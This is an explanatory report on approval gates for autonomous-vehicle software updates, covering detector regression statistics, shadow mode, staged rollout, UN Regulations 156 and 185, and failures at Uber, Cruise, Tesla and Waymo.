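| On foot, at night | 18,000 | 540 | 280 | 100 | 360 |
| Wheelchair users | 2,000 | 40 | 10 | 70 | 100 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,380 | 740 | 300 | 940 |

The new version misses almost a third fewer people overall, but it misses 5 per cent of wheelchair users, up from 2 per cent. The two versions gave different results in 80 encounters with wheelchair users, and in 70 of those only the new version missed the person. That is very unlikely to be chance if the encounters are independent. A reviewer should check that they are, because the 70 misses could come from a few people whom the cars recorded many times.

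The gate should block a general release. One of the sample requirements from Abbaspour and colleagues allows accuracy to differ by no more than 2 per cent between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between dry and wet roads. The team would catch the problem by applying the same limit to groups of people. The old version's accuracy ranges from 97 to 99 per cent across the three groups, which just passes, but the new version's ranges from 95 to 99.4 per cent, which fails. This rule isn't enough, because a detector that missed a tenth of every group would pass it. The gate also needs a limit on how much worse any group's result may get compared with the old version.

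If the team refuses the release, the car keeps the old version, which misses 180 more people at night than the new one. If the car's computer is fast enough, the team could run both detectors and have the car brake when either one detects a pedestrian. Together they would miss only 640 people, 30 of them wheelchair users. But the car would also brake for both detectors' false alarms, so the team would have to count those before choosing this option.

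If the team retrains again with more images of wheelchair users, it needs new recordings to test the result, because the developers have now seen the 70 failures. By the zero-failure rule, the team needs 3,000 new encounters without a new miss to show that the next version newly misses fewer than one wheelchair user in 1,000. Ordinary driving won't provide that many quickly, so the team would probably have to stage some.

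### How much old evidence still counts

Results from an old version support a new one only if the team can show that the new one is no worse, and each update weakens that support. Suppose 3 million km without an event gave 95 per cent confidence that the old version met its target, and a comparison gives 90 per cent confidence that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the 5 and 10 per cent doubts add up, leaving 85 per cent confidence that the new version meets the target. After six such updates, confidence could fall to 35 per cent. A team that releases software every two months could reach that level within a year, so it has to keep collecting fresh evidence.

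Hazard analyses, test scenarios and labelled recordings are easier to reuse than test results because they don't depend on the software version. But a good score on the recordings means less each time a team tunes its models against them.

### Silent running in customers' cars

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new version runs in customers' cars without controlling anything. It receives the same camera images as the active version, and the car records what the new version would have done.

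With 10,000 cars that each drive 40 km a day, the team collects 3 million km in about a week, while a hundred test cars would need two months. The cars only need to send a few seconds of recording around each disagreement. If the new version would have braked hard but the driver continued safely, the braking was probably a false alarm. If the old version braked for a pedestrian whom the new one didn't detect, the team has found a regression.

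Silent running can't reveal a pedestrian whom both versions miss, unless the driver brakes or swerves. Like replayed recordings, it also can't show what would have happened after the new version braked. Running the new version takes computing time, so the team has to prove that this never delays the active one. Even one disagreement every 100 km would produce 4,000 clips a day, too many for most teams to review by hand.

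### Limited rollout and rollback

The new version then takes control in a small part of the fleet. Suppose a carmaker has 500,000 cars that drive 20 million km a day in total, and it updates 1 per cent of them. If the update has a fault that causes a dangerous event every 200,000 km, those cars will have about one event a day, and the chance of a week without one is 0.1 per cent. But if the fault causes an event only every 5 million km, the chance of a week without one is 76 per cent.

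The first cars to receive an update have to resemble the rest of the fleet. A rollout to employees in one city in summer doesn't show how the update performs in snow. The team should also decide in advance which results will stop the rollout.

Crash counts can mislead if nobody records the distance driven. If a new software version has 4 crashes in 2 million km and the old one has 10 in 10 million km, the new version has fewer crashes but twice the crash rate. For this reason, Consumer Reports (2026) asked the American regulator to require reports of the mileage driven with the automated system on, along with crash reports.

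Near misses provide information sooner. In October, the European Commission presented research on measures that could warn of danger before a crash, tested on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means the measure would rate a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. That may be good enough to compare two software versions over many drives, but it is too unreliable to judge a single event.

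If the results are bad, the carmaker goes back to the old version. It has to test this rollback before the rollout, because the old detector may not work with a new map format or brake controller from the same update. Rolling back also restores the fault that the update was meant to fix.

### UN Regulation 156

In countries that apply it, UN Regulation 156 sets the rules for managing software updates. It defines software as digital data and instructions, which seems to include a neural network's trained weights. It also counts a change to configuration parameters as an update. Installing a retrained detector is therefore a software update even if nobody has edited code, and so is raising a confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

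The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that the regulation requires audits, in which the authority examines how the manufacturer manages updates and interviews the people involved. The authority then issues a certificate that lasts up to three years, and it can check at any time whether the manufacturer still complies. If the certificate expires, existing vehicle approvals stay valid.

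For each update, the manufacturer has to consider three questions from UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021):

- Does the information package, the file behind the approval, need new entries?
- Do the earlier test results no longer cover the modified vehicle?
- Does a change to the vehicle's functions affect its type approval?

If an update affects the approval, the manufacturer has to contact the authority, which can extend the existing approval or ask for more tests. The manufacturer also has to record which approved systems the update may affect, whether those systems still meet their requirements, whether it asked for approval, and that the update passed verification and validation.

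The second question is the hardest for a retrained detector. The authority ran its braking tests with the old detector, so strictly they no longer cover the car. But the manufacturer could repeat the tests, get the same results and argue that nothing relevant has changed. The detector that misses more wheelchair users could easily pass, because standard tests use only a few kinds of artificial pedestrian.

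Carmakers and regulators have agreed for years that some software updates need a new approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that OICA, the carmakers' international association, supported approval for new versions of AI software that are relevant to type approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of another document, a retrained system is a new version that needs verification, validation and assessment again, then a controlled update under Regulation 156. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a recommendation that updates should not "significantly" modify certified functions without renewed certification. None of these summaries defines a significant change in a detector's behaviour.

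The regulation also provides for a software identification number, which links the software to a particular approval. The number has to change only if an update leads to an extension or a new approval, so two cars with the same number can have different detectors. An investigator therefore also needs the exact software version.

A manufacturer may want to update cars that customers already own after the rules or hardware for new cars have changed. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to let manufacturers apply for separate approvals for registered cars and avoid repeating tests where possible. The plan would also add software identification numbers to 13 regulations, including those on emergency braking and driver assistance. The UN working party discussed the plan in September but had not adopted it.

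### Regulation 185 and learning on the road

Draft Regulation 185 on automated driving assumes that the software does not change how it drives by learning in the car. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) calls this a prohibition in its heading but an assumption in its explanation. The manufacturer can still collect data from its fleet, retrain the model at its own site and send out the result as a new version.

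Approval is possible because the model stays fixed in the car. If 500,000 cars each learned from their own journeys, there would soon be 500,000 untested versions. But some values in the car still have to change. Qualcomm's example system recalibrates its sensors automatically and fetches new map data at least once a day. The team should set limits on such adjustments and test the system at those limits. New map data also needs its own checks, because a wrong road type could switch on a motorway feature in a town.

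The regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and reports from the road than on fixed pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sandhu and colleagues list three kinds of report: prompt notice of critical events, follow-up within 30 days where required, and safety data every year. Manufacturers must report collisions, emergency manoeuvres, driving outside the operational design domain and unauthorised modifications, among other events. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which summarises the parallel global regulation, explains that they must also use what they learn to refine their understanding of the hazards.

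Yearly data can hide a bad update. If one monthly version has five times the usual crash rate and the other eleven are normal, the yearly average rises by only a third. The manufacturer should therefore report events and distance driven separately for each version.

Governments are already discussing changes to these duties. In the proposals in GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposes explicitly linking findings from the road to corrective action and a review of the approval. It also wants manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. The United Kingdom has pointed out that the definition of a "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent, which matters because manufacturers have to report critical occurrences first.

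### China's controls

In China, manufacturers must file over-the-air updates with the industry ministry before sending them out, and updates to automated driving at Level 3 or above need the ministry's approval. The ministry and the market regulator tightened these controls in a joint notice in February 2025. That April, the ministry told carmakers not to use updates to test driver assistance on their customers without approval. Since January 2026, a mandatory standard, GB 44496, has set requirements similar to those in Regulation 156 for software updates in new vehicle types.

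A separate standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721, will apply to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China says its national rules are based on the UN draft but are more detailed.

Filing makes it harder for a company to change a car's behaviour without the government knowing. A filing doesn't show whether a retrained detector is safe, so the quality of the company's comparison matters as much as it does in Europe.

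### Slow fixes and fast mistakes

People can die while an update that fixes a known danger waits for approval. Suppose the 500,000 cars have one dangerous event per million km, or 20 a day in total, and the update would prevent half of them. During a four-week approval, the cars would have 280 dangerous events that the update would have prevented.

But if the update contains the fault that causes an event every 200,000 km, releasing it to every car adds 100 events a day. The total reaches 300 if the carmaker takes three days to notice the fault and reverse the update, and 2,800 if it takes four weeks. A one-week trial in 1 per cent of the cars would limit the events caused by the fault to about seven. It would also delay most of the update's benefit, so about 70 events that a full release could have prevented would still happen. The best choice depends on how likely such a fault is and how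 quickly the carmaker would notice it.

The case for approving updates quickly applies only to those that make the car safer. If an update adds hands-off driving on a new kind of road, waiting another month doesn't make customers less safe. Companies often combine both kinds of change in one update, and an authority could reasonably insist on separating them. Otherwise the new feature could delay the safety fix, or be rushed through approval because the fix is urgent.

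A carmaker can also respond to a danger in two steps. It first limits the function with ordinary code, for example by switching off hands-off driving at night. Engineers can check that change in days. The carmaker then retrains the detector and takes the time to test it properly. This works less well for emergency braking, because switching it off at night would remove protection that usually works.

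Authorities could shorten the wait by agreeing in advance which changes a manufacturer may make, which tests each change must pass, and which results would require a new approval. Such a plan would have to set limits for each group of road users, not just for the total number of missed pedestrians.

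## How have approval gates failed?

Outsiders rarely learn about a release decision unless something goes wrong afterwards. The cases below, from Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo, involve three kinds of failure. A company may have no criterion for the danger that later causes harm. It may have a criterion but accept poor evidence that the system meets it. Or the people in charge may overrule or ignore a warning.

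| Case | Decision that went wrong | Who could have stopped it | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Testing on public roads with one operator per car | Uber's head of operations or the state of Arizona | Missing criterion and ignored warnings |
| Cruise, 2023 | Releasing a car that could drive on after hitting someone | Cruise's managers | Missing criterion |
| Tesla, 2023 | Relying on a software update to keep drivers attentive | Tesla | Poor evidence and an ignored warning |
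| Waymo, 2026 | Driving on freeways after a fix that did not work | Waymo or the state of California | Poor evidence |

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had turned into a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations.

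The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then changed its classification of her again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
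| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it consistently classified that person as one. A test that only counted detections could have missed this fault, because the sensors detected her early and tracked her until the crash. The team needed a requirement for the predicted path as well as for detection.

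The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid false alarms and relied on the operator to step in, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. In that second, the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres. It then hit the woman at 39 mph without braking hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision completely.

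Police found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared. If it had braked that hard as soon as the software detected the emergency, and the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, it would have hit her at about 14 mph. She might also have had time to get out of the way.

Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

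Those simulations assumed perfect sensors. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research in Britain recreated the situation on a track with a dummy, the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

The last safeguard in Uber's car was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB names her inattention as the probable cause and estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It also blames Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision, since people are bad at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

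### What Uber already knew

Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. The company therefore knew about the hazard but did not require the software to handle it.

Uber also had warnings about its operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used videos from the cars to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the others, but supervisors still seldom checked the videos unless someone reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut operators from two per car to one, which let it run more test cars.

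Nobody at Uber's self-driving division had the sole job of judging the risk of road tests. The head of operations did this while also running the tests, so the person responsible for keeping the cars on the road was also responsible for taking them off it. After the crash, an internal audit recommended that Uber consistently require software to pass offline and track tests before going on the road, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. This suggests the company had not always enforced that gate.

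Arizona could have set its own approval gate, but it did not require an application for tests with a person in the car. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that state bodies told investigators they had not collected any safety information from developers. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the deadly crash.

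Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car had two operators, and a camera checked whether the operator in the driver's seat was watching the road. The company removed the one-second delay and set up a safety department separate from the developers. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The radar conflict was therefore solvable, and Uber could have required a fix before testing on public roads.

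Uber simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the woman 88 metres away and stopped in time. This is weak evidence, because the engineers had changed the software after studying the crash.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who had stepped into the road against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise (2024) published two outside reviews it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told the authorities.

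The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concludes that a human driver would probably have hit her too, because drivers typically need at least 1.1 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect.

The car stopped less than two seconds later, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, with the pedestrian underneath. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, which called for pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not accept the position because an edge on its map was wrongly labelled. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault.

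Pulling over after a minor bump is sensible, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. But when a person may be under the car, moving it is much more dangerous. A suitable criterion would require the car to stay where it is after possible contact with a person until someone has confirmed where that person is. Remote staff might have been able to do this, although Fortune (2024) reports that investigators could not establish exactly what they saw that evening.

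Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before this first injury to a pedestrian. By the zero-failure rule, such injuries happened less often than about once per 1.7 million miles. But no car had injured a pedestrian in those miles, so they provided no evidence about what a car would do afterward. A track test with a dummy under the car could have revealed the danger.

### What Cruise told the authorities

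At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer posted in the company's emergency channel that the car had moved after the impact. Before Cruise met city, state and federal officials that day, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In those meetings, Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but did not mention it. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly. Journalists saw a shorter version that ended before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

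Cruise's senior managers were preoccupied with media reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. They did not correct the company's public account after learning it was incomplete. Cruise had a written procedure for serious incidents, but one employee said staff abandoned it because it took too much manual work.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise deliberately misled the authorities. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. It could not establish for certain which video Cruise had shown to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV said that the video it saw left out the dragging, and that it had learned of the dragging from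 another agency.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. A full account of the crash on the first day would have let the DMV consider suspension much sooner. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also carried out a safety recall.

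### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot is an older Tesla driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. Drivers must supervise it constantly, so its safety depends on whether they do.

The NTSB had raised this problem years earlier. After a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers, including Tesla, find better ways to detect and alert inattentive drivers. It cannot force a manufacturer to act, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, can pursue safety defects.

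NHTSA spent about two years investigating roughly 1,000 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was on (ABC 17 News, *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*). At least 13 of the crashes were fatal (IoT World Today, *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*). NHTSA began discussing its concerns with Tesla on 16 October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall on 12 December (NHTSA, *Information Request ID RQ24009*, 2024). The recall covered just over two million cars. Tesla disagreed with the findings but agreed to add more warnings through a software update (Electrek, 2024).

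When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it immediately opened another to find out whether the update worked. It had three main reasons for doubt:

- **New crashes:** At least 20 cars with the update had crashed.
- **No earlier warnings:** With the driver-monitoring camera covered, NHTSA's tests found no difference in when the warnings started before and after the update.
- **Optional protection:** Owners had to switch on part of the fix themselves and could easily switch it off again.

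The 20 crashes prove little without the number of miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update. The camera test described in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) is stronger evidence because it compares the two versions directly. But it covers only one situation, and the update might have worked better with the camera uncovered.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8 per cent) had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent installation rate, but it does not show whether drivers watch the road more. Tesla could have tested the update on a sample of drivers first, with targets for how long they look away and how quickly they respond to a warning.

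It is unclear whether NHTSA has finished its second investigation. An outside check can also come too late. In this recall, NHTSA tested the remedy only after Tesla had sent it to customers.

### Waymo's freeway restrictions

On 18 May 2026, Waymo's driverless cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Restrictions and corrective measures followed, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars. In November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The same week, another seemed to try to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

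The DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from California's freeways starting 11 November. The order covers both the passenger service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including three outside California (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The DMV will lift the order when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

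The approval of the earlier fix was the gate that failed. Waymo has not published the evidence behind that approval, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests were too few or too easy. Suppose the company tested the fix at 300 closures and no car entered any of them. By the zero-failure rule, cars could still enter up to one closure in 100. If the fleet met 50 closures a day, a car could enter one as often as every two days.

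The three cars on Route 101 also show how a fleet can repeat a mistake. Cars with the same software may all misread the same cones, whereas human drivers differ, so a rare type of closure can put workers in danger several times in one night.

Waymo says nobody was hurt and there was no collision. Criteria based only on crashes would therefore have missed the problem, although Waymo's twelve release criteria also include traffic rules. Crash-based criteria would also have missed the problem behind Waymo's December 2025 software recall, in which cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. A company should treat such behavior as a reason to block a release before anyone is injured. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports two more recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

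### Fewer injuries overall

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference over that distance. But the result depends on Waymo's choice of comparable drivers and on how many human crashes go unreported, and it combines many software versions. It also provides little evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have been expected to have only about three fatal crashes in that distance at the average American rate.

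Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be dangerous near construction workers. The comparison with human drivers is based on past injuries, while the DMV acted to prevent a future one. The average is also a poor guide to how safe the cars are on freeways, because Waymo offered freeway rides in only some of its cities.

The ban means some passengers will travel in human-driven cars instead, which would lead to more injuries if the 82 per cent figure also held on freeways. Without the ban, though, passengers would receive much of the safety benefit, while road workers would face a danger they had not agreed to. A temporary ban seems reasonable because the fault is specific, the first fix failed and Waymo can continue to drive on city streets. A ban on all its driverless cars would be much harder to justify with these figures.

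### Gates that worked

When a gate stops a dangerous release, there is usually no crash or public investigation. Waymo, for example, has not described the events that led it to block deployments. If companies' gates stopped 50 dangerous releases and let four through, the public might hear only about the four. These cases therefore cannot show how often gates fail.

Bad decisions can also stay hidden for a long time. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, so a manager looking only at past accidents could have thought the safeguards were working. Companies could provide better evidence of whether their gates work by publishing how many release candidates they rejected, which criterion each one failed, and how often managers approved a release against a reviewer's advice.
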